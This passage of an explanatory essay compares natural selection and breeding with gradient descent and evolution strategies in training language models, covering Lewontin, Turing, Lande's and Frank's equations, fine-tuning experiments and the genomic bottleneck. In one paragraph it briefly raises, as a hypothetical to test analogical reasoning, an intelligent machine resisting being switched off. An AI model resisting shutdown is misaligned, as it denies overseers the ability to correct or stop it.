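# Design and natural selection as models of how human and artificial minds acquire their abilities

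## Natural selection, breeding, engineering and machine training

Natural selection shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and each person then spends a lifetime learning. To make artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as large language models, the programs behind chatbots, engineers choose a general structure and a target for training, and an automatic procedure finds the rest. For most of the history of AI research, the human mind was the only example of general intelligence available to study, so its origin was an obvious place to look for hints. People have compared the two processes to argue about how hard intelligence is to build, how quickly machines might gain abilities, and whether machines would pursue goals their makers never intended.

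### Selection and design

Natural selection is change in a population because heritable differences among its members affect how many descendants they leave. The usual short statement comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in body, physiology and behaviour.
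2. Differential fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more.

While all three conditions hold, the population changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They leave more cubs, which inherit the long legs, so long legs become more common over many generations. Given enough time, selection for one small improvement after another could turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye.

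Lewontin pointed out that the conditions require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits could pass through genes or culture. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection doesn't even require living things. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added one RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants, and in some environments a variant was copied faster than the original and took over the mixture. One such variant resisted a chemical that slows copying, and had an advantage only when that chemical was present. The original then doubled every 4.1 minutes and the variant every 2.0, but without the chemical both doubled every minute.

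In a 1985 version, quoted in the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the three conditions both necessary and sufficient. That is probably too strong. His own bacteria are a problem for the claim, because every cell of either strain splits into two, so the strains differ in speed and not in number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith has used a case of this kind as a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes populations that meet all three conditions but don't change, because selection keeps a mixture of types in balance. These problems matter little for wolves but more for AI, where the things that "reproduce" are computer files and product lines, and conclusions can depend a good deal on how loosely one reads the wording.

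Selective breeding differs from natural selection in that people decide which individuals reproduce, based on traits the people want. It meets the same three conditions, because the second requires only that some individuals leave more offspring than others, whatever the reason. A racing pigeon, for example, has chicks because a breeder liked its speed. The breeder doesn't need to know how muscles or nerves produce that speed. He can't produce a new variation on demand, so he waits for a faster bird to hatch and then breeds from it.

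Engineers instead work by design, which here means making or changing a thing by foresight, based on some understanding of how it works. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses flight as an example in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the range of a human mind). The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds. They and other engineers studied how animals fly, worked out principles of aerodynamics, used whatever tools were at hand, and tested hypotheses, rather than breeding flying machines through generations of automated search.

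They also did a lot of trial and error, so that cannot be what separates selection from design. Prediction is a better candidate, because an engineer has at least a rough idea of what a change will do before making it. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich say this is why technology advances in leaps and wholesale replacements, whereas natural selection mostly moves a population by small variations on what is already there.

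### Training a language model

Making a language model combines design with automatic search. The model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units, usually in layers, with the output of one layer feeding the next. Engineers first choose its architecture, which determines which units connect to which but not the weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each connection counts. A large model has many billions of weights. They start at random values, so at first the network produces gibberish.

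The engineers also choose a loss function, a formula that scores the network's errors. A language model's basic task is to read text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, about 4.6 if it was 0.01, and zero if it was 1.

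Training uses a method called gradient descent to make this number small. For each batch of text, a program calculates how much raising or lowering each weight slightly would change the loss. It then changes all the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the loss and goes on to the next batch, without a person deciding what any particular weight should be.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The network predicts tokens across an enormous body of text, and its errors are corrected as it goes. Predicting the next word in a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, and predicting the next line of a program well requires some understanding of what the program does, so the network acquires a good deal of both without anyone writing down rules for either. The resulting network can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a dependable assistant.

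After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model to shape its behaviour. They may train it on examples of good answers, and they commonly add reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a person, another model or a program (for example, one that checks whether code runs) scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning usually starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts them.

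People who train neural networks understand the training procedure much better than the networks it produces. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, describe the learned structure of these networks as mostly incomprehensible and say this differs sharply from nearly everything else engineers build.

The outer process builds or edits a mind, and the inner process is the thinking or learning that the mind then does. Byrnes gives the example of a program trained to play the video game Pac-Man. The inner process takes in the pixels and picks moves, while the outer process, which probably uses gradient descent, edits the program so that it tends to improve. In humans, the inner process is the brain taking in sensation and controlling movement. The outer process is natural selection, which acted through the genome to change brains over generations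 in ways that tended to raise inclusive genetic fitness. Inclusive fitness is a measure of how far an organism's traits spread its genes, through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

The match is suggestive but inexact, because humans have an extra layer. Learning during a lifetime is an inner process relative to natural selection, but it is also an outer process, since it keeps changing a person's knowledge and habits of thought. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers a question, although the model can pick up a pattern from the text it is processing. People therefore disagree about whether gradient descent corresponds to natural selection or to childhood learning.

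### Darwin, Butler and Turing

Natural selection has been compared with breeding since Darwin proposed the theory. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he wrote that he chose the term natural selection "to mark its relation to man's power of selection". Breeders had shown that selection could reshape pigeons and cattle, and Darwin began his chapter *Natural Selection* by asking whether the same principle could apply in nature.

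He did not claim much for the resemblance taken by itself. In a letter of May 1860 to the botanist John Henslow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* quotes, Darwin wrote that the analogy with domestic breeds, together with what was known of the struggle for existence and of variability, made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree". That was enough to make it worth trying out on a large number of facts. (Some scholars reject this account of how Darwin reasoned.)

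In June 1863, four years after the *Origin*, the English writer Samuel Butler extended the comparison to machines. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared under the name Cellarius in The Press, in Christchurch, New Zealand. He traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, and compared the shrinking of clocks into watches with the decrease in size from some much larger early vertebrates to their living relatives. He took useless leftover parts in some machines as signs of ancestry. He expected machines to become humanity's successors, free of "evil passions", and ended by calling for all of them to be destroyed.

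It is hard to tell how serious Butler was, but he saw clearly that usefulness to people had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. That makes his mechanical kingdom a case of breeding. He added that machines would depend on people to reproduce until they acquired reproductive organs of their own.

The mathematician Alan Turing applied the comparison to minds. Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a human being in written conversation, and guessed that it would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away, and he wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

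Turing's alternative was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program could be short. Since nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, the experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this procedure to evolution, matching the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

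He expected the experimenter to be faster than natural selection for two reasons. Survival of the fittest measures advantages slowly, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed this up. The experimenter also doesn't have to rely on random changes, because someone who finds out why a machine does badly will probably have an idea of what to change.

The first reason seems sound. A developer can compare two small networks in an afternoon, without waiting to see which leaves more descendants. The second holds only as far as the experimenter can find the cause of a weakness, and a few pages later Turing predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Modern training partly avoids this difficulty in a way he did not describe. Gradient descent calculates a helpful direction of change for every weight, so the changes are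 far from random even though nobody has found the cause of the weakness.

Turing also argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child learning a poem this way would have to be punished many times. He wanted other channels, such as language, to carry most of the teaching. Current practice partly supports him, since language models learn from a vast quantity of text before reinforcement learning begins.

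### When an analogy is evidence

Turing's list of matching parts offers a way to look at the problem, but it is not by itself evidence that AI will develop as life did. Bartha, in *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*, starts from a principle of the philosopher Mary Hesse. Suppose two cases share some known features, and we want to infer that a further feature of the familiar case also belongs to the new one. The argument is legitimate only if the known features are causally related to the further one in the familiar case, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causal relation holds in the new case.

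A bird's wing is evidence about an aeroplane's because the physics that lets wings produce lift in birds also applies to metal wings. Birds also build nests, but wings don't cause nest-building, so an aeroplane's wings are no reason to expect it to build one.

By this test, Darwin's analogy supports one conclusion but not another. Breeding changes pigeons because some heritable variants leave more offspring than others, and the same cause operates in the wild whether or not anyone is choosing. Pigeon breeding is therefore evidence that wild species can change a great deal, but not that they change in directions that suit people, since that part of the result came from the breeder's preferences, which have no counterpart in nature. The same test applies to arguments about AI. People are intelligent and fear death, but concluding from this that an intelligent machine would resist being switched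 off requires an account of what produced the fear and a reason to think the same cause is present in the machine.

To apply the test one has to know which process in AI is supposed to share a cause with evolution. Writers have had at least three in mind, often without stating which:

- A training run. Gradient descent takes the place of natural selection, and the trained network takes the place of the brain. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, sets out an argument of this form in order to dispute it: evolution produced human minds whose abilities then grew far faster than evolution could add to them, so training might produce something inside an AI that outpaces its own training. Erden and Faltings offer a different reading, in which the random starting weights are a pool of variation and gradient descent amplifies the useful ones. They add that this happens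 only once, with no fresh variation on top of what has already formed.
- The work of AI researchers. Here people try out architectures and training methods and keep what works. Turing's experimenter belongs here. So does the picture that Byrnes prefers, in which the program code corresponds to the genome and the engineers who wrote it stand where evolution stood.
- Competition among finished models. Companies release models, users and developers adopt some and drop others, and features of the successful ones reappear in later models. Butler's machines evolved in roughly this way. As Boudry and Friederich report, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that this competition meets Lewontin's three conditions. They accept that it meets them in a minimal sense, but doubt that much follows while people with foresight do the selecting.

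An objection to one of these comparisons may not apply to the others. For example, an ordinary training run adjusts a single network and has no population of networks leaving offspring, which is a good reason to doubt that Lewontin's conditions describe it. That objection does not apply to a market in which many models compete and developers copy the most successful ones.

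## Mutation and selection compared with gradient descent

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve something through many small changes, but a single trial yields much more information in gradient descent.

A cycle of natural selection starts with reproduction. Cells make occasional errors, or mutations, when they copy DNA, and in sexual species each offspring also gets a new mixture of its parents' genes. The offspring grows a body and a brain, and if it leaves more descendants than average, its gene variants become more common. A wolf cub may carry one mutation that lengthens its legs and another that weakens its eyes. The number of cubs it later raises depends on both mutations and a great deal of luck, so that number doesn't show which mutation helped.

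Each cycle of gradient descent depends on backpropagation, in which a program works backwards from the loss through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. For example, a network with two weights in a row multiplies its input by the first weight and the result by the second. With weights of 3 and 0.5 and an input of 2, the output is 3. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 4. The program finds that raising the second weight would reduce the loss at a rate of 24 per unit, and raising the first would reduce it at a rate of 4 per unit. It raises each weight by a hundredth of its rate, to 3.04 and 0.74. The output is now about 4.5 and the loss about 0.25.

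In a network with two weights, mutation and selection would add a random number to each weight, measure the loss again, and keep or discard both changes. That trial shows whether the two changes together helped, but not which of them did. Backpropagation calculates how quickly the loss changes with each weight, even when there are billions of weights, and takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction.

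### Two equations for climbing a slope

Biologists summarise one round of selection with an equation named after the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ is the list of the population's average trait values, and Δz̄ is their change in one generation. The selection gradient, β, measures how much relative fitness rises with each extra unit of a trait when the other traits stay the same. G is the genetic covariance matrix, a table of how much heritable variation each trait has and how much the traits vary together.

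Suppose each extra centimetre of leg raises a wolf's relative fitness by 0.1, and body mass has no effect. Let the heritable variance be 4 for leg length (in square centimetres) and 3 for mass (in square kilograms), with a covariance of 2, since long-legged wolves tend to be heavy. Average leg length grows by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 centimetres. Average mass also rises, by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 kilograms, although selection didn't favour heavy wolves. Now suppose that each extra kilogram also lowers fitness by 0.2. Average leg length changes by 4 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0 centimetres, even though longer legs would help, and average mass changes by 2 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.4 kilograms.

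The corresponding equation for gradient descent is:

Δθ = −η∇L

The weights are θ, the loss is L, and ∇L lists the rates at which the loss rises with each weight. Engineers choose the learning rate, η, to set the size of the step. The minus sign is needed because training lowers a loss, whereas selection raises fitness. If we define performance as the negative of the loss, both equations multiply an uphill slope by a factor that sets how far to move.

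Both therefore climb, at least when the steps are small. The gain in height is roughly the sum of the slope in each direction times the distance moved that way. Gradient descent moves every weight the way its own slope points, so no term in the sum is negative. In Lande's equation a single trait can move against its slope, but the total can't be negative, because it equals the variance in fitness that heritable traits account for. In the second wolf example legs contribute nothing and mass contributes 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so average fitness still rises by about 8 per cent. A long step can overshoot the top of a hill, and the hill can move if the prey also change.

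### Frank's law

The biologist Steven Frank has placed these two equations in a larger family. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change in any set of traits or weights as:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

- The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or weight. In biology it is the selection gradient, and in training it is the gradient of the loss with its sign reversed.
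- The metric, M, rescales the force and can turn it. For natural selection it is the covariance matrix of the traits. In plain gradient descent it is the learning rate, applied equally in every direction. Newton's method, an older technique for finding the top of a hill, uses the inverse of the surface's curvature, so it takes long steps where the ground is straight and short ones where it bends.
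- The bias, b, is any systematic change that the current slope doesn't cause. Many training programs add momentum, which carries on part of the previous steps. Some also pull every weight towards zero. A biological example is mutation that tends to push a trait one way.
- The noise, ξ, averages to zero. In training it comes mostly from estimating the slope on a small random batch of data. Among animals it includes luck in who survives.

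Frank derives this from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe any change in a population's average. It splits the change into two parts. The first arises because individuals with some trait values leave more descendants, and it equals the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. The second arises because offspring differ systematically from their parents. Fitting a straight line to fitness against the traits turns the first part into a variance times a slope, which is Mf, and the second part becomes b. Frank then lets the population shrink towards a single point, so that the fitted slope becomes an ordinary gradient. The algorithm then has to supply M, because there is no longer a population to determine it.

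That change in M can slow evolution, because a population can move only in directions in which its members already differ. Strong selection for long legs makes short-legged variants rare, and the loss of variation slows further change until mutation restores it. Gradient descent does not use up variation in this way, because an engineer sets the learning rate. Some algorithms that imitate a population are designed to avoid the shortage. CMA-ES, for example, samples random candidates around its current best guess and adjusts their spread so that it stays wide in directions where the objective curves less.

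Frank's law helps show which parts of two algorithms correspond. But it can't show that evolution and training behave alike in other ways, because Frank calls it a notational partition of change, not an empirical hypothesis. A process that made things worse could also be written in this form, with a large b.

### When random mutation becomes gradient descent

A stronger result came from a group of physicists. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that one simple kind of mutation and selection follows the gradient without ever calculating it. Their procedure uses a single network:

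1. Add an independent random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Measure the loss again.
3. Keep the mutated network if the loss has not risen. If it has risen by an amount ΔU, keep it anyway with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise go back to the old weights.
4. Repeat.

The parameter β (unrelated to Lande's β) controls how often harmful mutations survive. When β is 1,000, a mutation that raises the loss by 0.001 survives about 37 per cent of the time. When β is infinite, no mutation that raises the loss survives.

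For very small mutations and a finite β, the weights drift down the gradient exactly as in gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random jitter. When β is infinite, they still drift down the gradient, but at a speed of σ/√(2π) regardless of the slope's steepness. The drift occurs because mutations pointing slightly downhill survive more often than those pointing slightly uphill, and everything else about them averages out.

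Whitelam and colleagues checked this on a network with 90 weights that had to reproduce a sine wave. The average over 1,000 runs with mutation closely followed the path of gradient descent. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, each weight, averaged over 100 runs, was nearly the same as under gradient descent. With larger mutations, the network could still learn, but it followed a different path from gradient descent. Beyond a certain size, mutations stopped it from learning in any reasonable time.

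The proof concerns the average of many runs. In one of Whitelam and colleagues' tests, with β at 1,000, that average resembled the gradient descent path, but individual runs looked little like it. Life on Earth contains many lineages, but they interact, so it is more like one run than an average of a thousand. The proof also doesn't cover populations whose members exchange information, or mutations that add and remove connections. Whitelam and colleagues state that such schemes don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

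### How much a random step achieves

Even when both methods follow the same path, mutation and selection are slower than gradient descent. The weights of a network with 10,000 weights can be treated as a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Gradient descent moves that point straight down the slope, while a random mutation moves it almost entirely sideways. The average size of the part of a random step that lies along the gradient is about √(2/(πn)) of the step's length, where n is the number of dimensions. For 10,000 dimensions that is 0.008, and half of the random steps go uphill and make the network worse.

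If we discard the harmful half of the mutations, we advance 0.004 of a step length per trial, so it takes about 250 trials to descend as far as one gradient step of the same length. The formula that Whitelam and colleagues derived for infinite β gives the same figure, because a drift of σ/√(2π) is 0.004 of a mutation whose length is σ√n. A gradient step takes about as much arithmetic as three trials, so gradient descent's advantage for equal arithmetic is about eighty to one. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, the same reasoning gives 210,000 trials for each gradient step.

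This calculation assumes a straight slope. On a curved one, the sideways movement also worsens the result, so random steps have to be shorter and compare even less favorably with gradient descent.

Natural selection is better than this in one respect, since it tests many individuals at once and, in many species, mixes their genes. The physicist David MacKay estimated how much the mixing helps in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad regardless of the others. Fitness is the number of good bits, and the less fit half of the offspring die in every generation. Without sex, the species gains at most about one bit of information per generation, however long its genome, but with sex it can gain on the order of √G bits, or roughly ten thousand for a genome of 100 million bits.

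The one-bit limit resembles Turing's point about teaching by reward and punishment. A cull that kills half of all offspring gives only a yes-or-no signal for each one. In an asexual species, two helpful mutations that arise in different lineages compete, and one is usually lost unless it happens again in the winning lineage. Sexual reproduction can put both into the same descendant. It also makes siblings' genomes differ in many bits at once. If half of a genome's 100 million bits are good, random mixing gives the number of good bits per offspring a standard deviation of about 5,000, and keeping the better half of the offspring raises the average by about 4,000.

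MacKay's figure for sexual reproduction is probably too high, because real genes interact. Comparing ten thousand bits with the billions of rates that one backward pass calculates also overstates gradient descent's advantage, since many of those rates reflect accidents of the particular batch of text and many repeat each other. Still, gradient descent gets much more feedback per cycle, and a training step lasts seconds while a human generation lasts decades.

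### Fine-tuning language models by random perturbation

Despite these numbers, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, improved a language model by making random changes to its weights, which most researchers had assumed was hopeless. They used only 30 random variants per step. Earlier work of this kind had used 10,000 or more, on networks with at most a few million weights.

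Evolution strategies are a family of methods dating from the 1960s. In the version that Qiu and colleagues used, a program makes 30 copies of the model and adds a small random number to every weight in each copy. It scores each copy on a task and rescales the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then multiplies each copy's random numbers by its rescaled score, so that changes count positively if the copy scored above average and negatively if it scored below. Finally, it averages the results and moves the original model a little in that direction.

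Evolution strategies differ from survival of the fittest in the usual sense because no copy survives into the next round. But the weighted average is the covariance between score and mutation, the first part of the Price equation, so Frank lists evolution strategies among the methods that have the form Mf.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on small open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, with only the best reinforcement learning result for each model.

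| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

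The comparison somewhat favored reinforcement learning, because Qiu and colleagues searched for good settings for each model separately but used one setting throughout for evolution strategies. However, it covered only one kind of puzzle, and much of the later work comes from the same laboratory, Cognizant AI Lab.

Thirty is also the number of copies per step, not per run. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, a follow-up from that laboratory, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) ran 500 steps with 30 copies each and tested every copy on 800 problems, for a total of 15,000 variants and 12 million answers.

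### Why so few samples suffice

Dailey and colleagues found that early in these runs, a fair share of the 30 copies outperformed the model they came from. Later, nearly all of them did worse than it for long stretches, yet the model kept improving. The same thing happened on Countdown, on small Sudoku puzzles, and in a 60,000-weight network trained from scratch to recognise handwritten digits.

Dailey and colleagues explain this by the geometry of random steps. In billions of dimensions, random steps of a given kind all have almost the same length. So if moving any distance from the current weights tends to do damage, it lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared drop, and the remaining differences partly reflect which copies happened to move along the gradient. To check this, they tested 300 random directions at several distances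 each. Most directions that scored relatively well at a long distance, where all of them were worse than the original, also did so at a short one.

In the simplified model, averaging over more copies leaves the part of the update that lies along the gradient the same size, but divides the sideways part by the square root of the number of copies. Averaging over thirty copies therefore cuts the sideways part by a factor of about 5.5.

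For a model with seven billion weights, that still leaves the sideways part about 15,000 times larger than the useful part. The method works anyway because the final update is much shorter than the trial steps, about one eleventh as long with the settings that Dailey and colleagues used. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the update does about 1/120 as much damage as each trial step. Its useful part, at least in the simplified model, is still comparable to that of a typical trial step. The trial steps can therefore be long enough to produce measurable differences in score without making the update too long to be safe.

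Two further experiments support this account. When Dailey and colleagues used much smaller trial steps, more of the copies beat the original, but training was slower because noise obscured the differences in score. When they followed only the best of the 30 copies, scaled down to the length of a normal update, the model improved, but less than with the weighted average. So the method depends more on pooling weak evidence from all the copies than on finding a good one.

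So much sideways movement may do so little harm partly because fine-tuning a pretrained model needs changes in only a few directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small number of combinations of weights can work as well as adjusting all of them. If a task depended on only 200 such combinations, the part of a random step outside them would be harmless. Within those 200 dimensions, the average alignment with the gradient would be about 0.056, seven times the figure for 10,000 dimensions.

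Another proposal is that pretraining brings a model's weights close to those of many improved versions. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of large pretrained models, kept the variants that did best on a task, and combined their answers by vote. This did about as well as standard fine-tuning methods. In small models, variants that improved on the original were too rare for random search to find.

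Later tests make this look less general. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar search with 18 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The search made 300 random variants of each model, kept the best 20 and tested those on new problems. In 12 of the 18 models, some of these variants still beat the original, but on average only a fifth of the 20 did. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) added a random bias to the model's output scores instead of changing its weights. On most reasoning tasks this worked as well as changing the weights, or better. They conclude that the gains can come from producing varied answers, selecting and voting, without any special experts near the original weights. This is a serious problem for the thickets explanation of voting results, but less of one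 for Qiu and colleagues, whose method produces a single model that doesn't vote.

Some researchers doubt that direct random search is reliable at this scale. *Hyper-ES* (2026) proves that random directions in very high dimensions are nearly at right angles to the useful one, and argues that direct evolution strategies are therefore "ineffective and unstable" for large language models. It proposes searching only among a few directions that gradient descent has already found useful. The geometry is right, but the results from Qiu and from Dailey suggest that direct search can still work when movement at right angles to the useful direction does little harm.

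The number of samples needed also depends on the score. A score based on the probability the model gave to the correct answer changes slightly with almost any change in the weights, and *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work that succeeded with only one pair of opposite mutations per step. A score that only marks answers right or wrong is often the same for both members of a pair, in which case the step gives no information about how to change the weights. Rescaling makes small samples even less informative, because when two copies' scores differ, it always converts them to +1 and −1, regardless of the size of the difference.

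These results all concern fine-tuning. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining by random perturbation needs large populations, which is roughly what we would expect if small samples work in fine-tuning because gradient descent has already done most of the learning. Evolution had no pretrained brain to start from, so the success with 30 copies is only weak evidence that blind search could have built the language model from scratch.

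### What a shared formula leaves out

A sceptic can accept all the mathematics so far and still object that it is little help in predicting what each process will find. Frank's law fits any process. Whitelam and colleagues proved an equivalence, but under conditions that living things often don't meet.

One of those conditions is smoothness, because the proof needs mutations so small that the loss changes almost in a straight line. A mutation in DNA typically replaces one letter with another, so it can't be made arbitrarily small, and its effect can range from none to fatal. For a trait such as height, which depends on very many genes with small effects, the population average does move smoothly, so the analogy is better there than for a trait that depends on one gene.

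The noise also differs. In the proof it is equally strong in all directions, while in training it comes from the choice of data and is stronger in some directions than in others. I doubt this matters much for most arguments about AI, since engineers already use many variants of gradient descent that differ in step size and noise. Few people think an AI's goals depend on which variant the engineers pick.

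Populations and recombination seem to be more important differences. A population spread over an uneven landscape can split into groups that evolve in different directions, and in nature these groups can become separate species. An ordinary training run has only one network, which can't split. Sexual reproduction combines useful mutations from separate lineages, though each parent passes on only a random half of its genes. Training combines evidence by averaging the gradients from many examples into one change to one network. Fitness also depends on predators, rivals and mates that are evolving too, while the loss function in pretraining stays fixed.

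There is some direct evidence that the search method affects the result. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It measured how often at least one of k attempts at a mathematics problem was correct. On school mathematics, the two methods typically did equally well with two attempts, and evolution strategies did better with more. Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate on the first attempt but narrowed their range of answers, so with enough attempts some of the untuned models overtook their reinforcement-trained versions. The untuned models did not overtake the versions tuned by evolution strategies in this way.

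Hayes and colleagues think the reason is that evolution strategies reward a group of slightly different networks, which favours weights that still work after small disturbances. Reinforcement learning directly raises the probability of answers that scored well. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also reports that evolution strategies and GRPO can match in accuracy but differ in geometry. Whitelam and colleagues found that evolution and gradient descent produce the same networks on the same smooth loss, but neither of the two comparisons above tests that case. Developers do use reinforcement learning on real models, though, and the choice between it and evolution strategies makes a difference that a test of first answers would miss.

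Another objection is that gradient descent is more like childhood learning. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that natural selection works on the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules, whereas gradient descent is a learning rule that people chose. Steven Byrnes replied that this was basically correct, but that another school of thought, which he associated with the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives learning during life a smaller role. If Byrnes is right, Lande's equation and the gradient descent update have the same form but apply to different things, and a mutation can change habits of thought only through years of growth and learning.

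## What is passed on: genomes, weights and text

Parents pass on a genome, not a trained brain, so a mutation has to act through growth and learning. The child's brain grows from genetic instructions, and the child inherits nothing the parents learned except what they teach. A trained language model is a file of weights, and anyone who copies the file gets everything the model has learned. Much of the disagreement about which part of AI development corresponds to evolution stems from this difference.

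### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome comes to 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. (Each person has two copies, one from each parent, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little.)

An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. A complete list of them would have to identify the neuron each synapse leads to, which takes 37 bits per synapse because there are nearly 100 billion neurons. Even without the strength of each connection, the list would need 3.7 quadrillion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

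Estimates of the shortfall depend on what people count. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, considered only the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and got five to six orders of magnitude. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives at least six. Small animals don't have this problem. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect to which takes about 90,000 bits, so its genome could hold about two thousand copies of the table. The human genome is only about thirty times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

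The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). Anything evolution contributes to a brain's wiring has to be encoded in the genome, which is too small to list every connection and so must contain rules for making them. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a regular grid of any size. Real neurons also carry surface molecules that help growing fibres find the right partners.

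The genome is too small to list every synapse, but that doesn't show how much of an adult's brain comes from learning. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes first compared the size of the genome with the number of synapses to argue that people learn almost all their knowledge after birth. After a reader objected, he added a correction noting that 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store no information. He thinks the conclusion survives even on very conservative assumptions. That seems right for facts, since nobody is born knowing French or the rules of chess, but it is less clear for skills.

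A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Zador's best example is two closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concluded that most animal behaviour comes from programs present at birth, and that animals can learn quickly because their brains are already so well organised.

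He also explained why evolution doesn't make every ability innate. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, while a competitor starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. All else being equal, the first species wins because more of its young survive that month. But a fruit-eating animal can't be born knowing where this year's fruit is. It may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are. Humans are among the animals that rely most on learning, and they have perhaps the longest period of immaturity of any animal.

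### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador's argument left open whether short rules could produce a network that does something as specific as building a web, or only one with a regular pattern like a grid. He and three colleagues tested this on artificial networks in the 2024 paper led by Shuvaev. One network did a task, and a much smaller one, the "genome", generated the first network's weights.

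Every neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark real neurons. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. The first layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits connects 784 input pixels to 800 neurons, so a program builds it by running the genome network 627,200 times, once for each pair.

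The training went round a loop:

1. Start with random weights in the large network and train it on the task for a short time. For the digits, this meant 10,000 images.
2. Train the genome network to reproduce the large network's improved weights as closely as it can.
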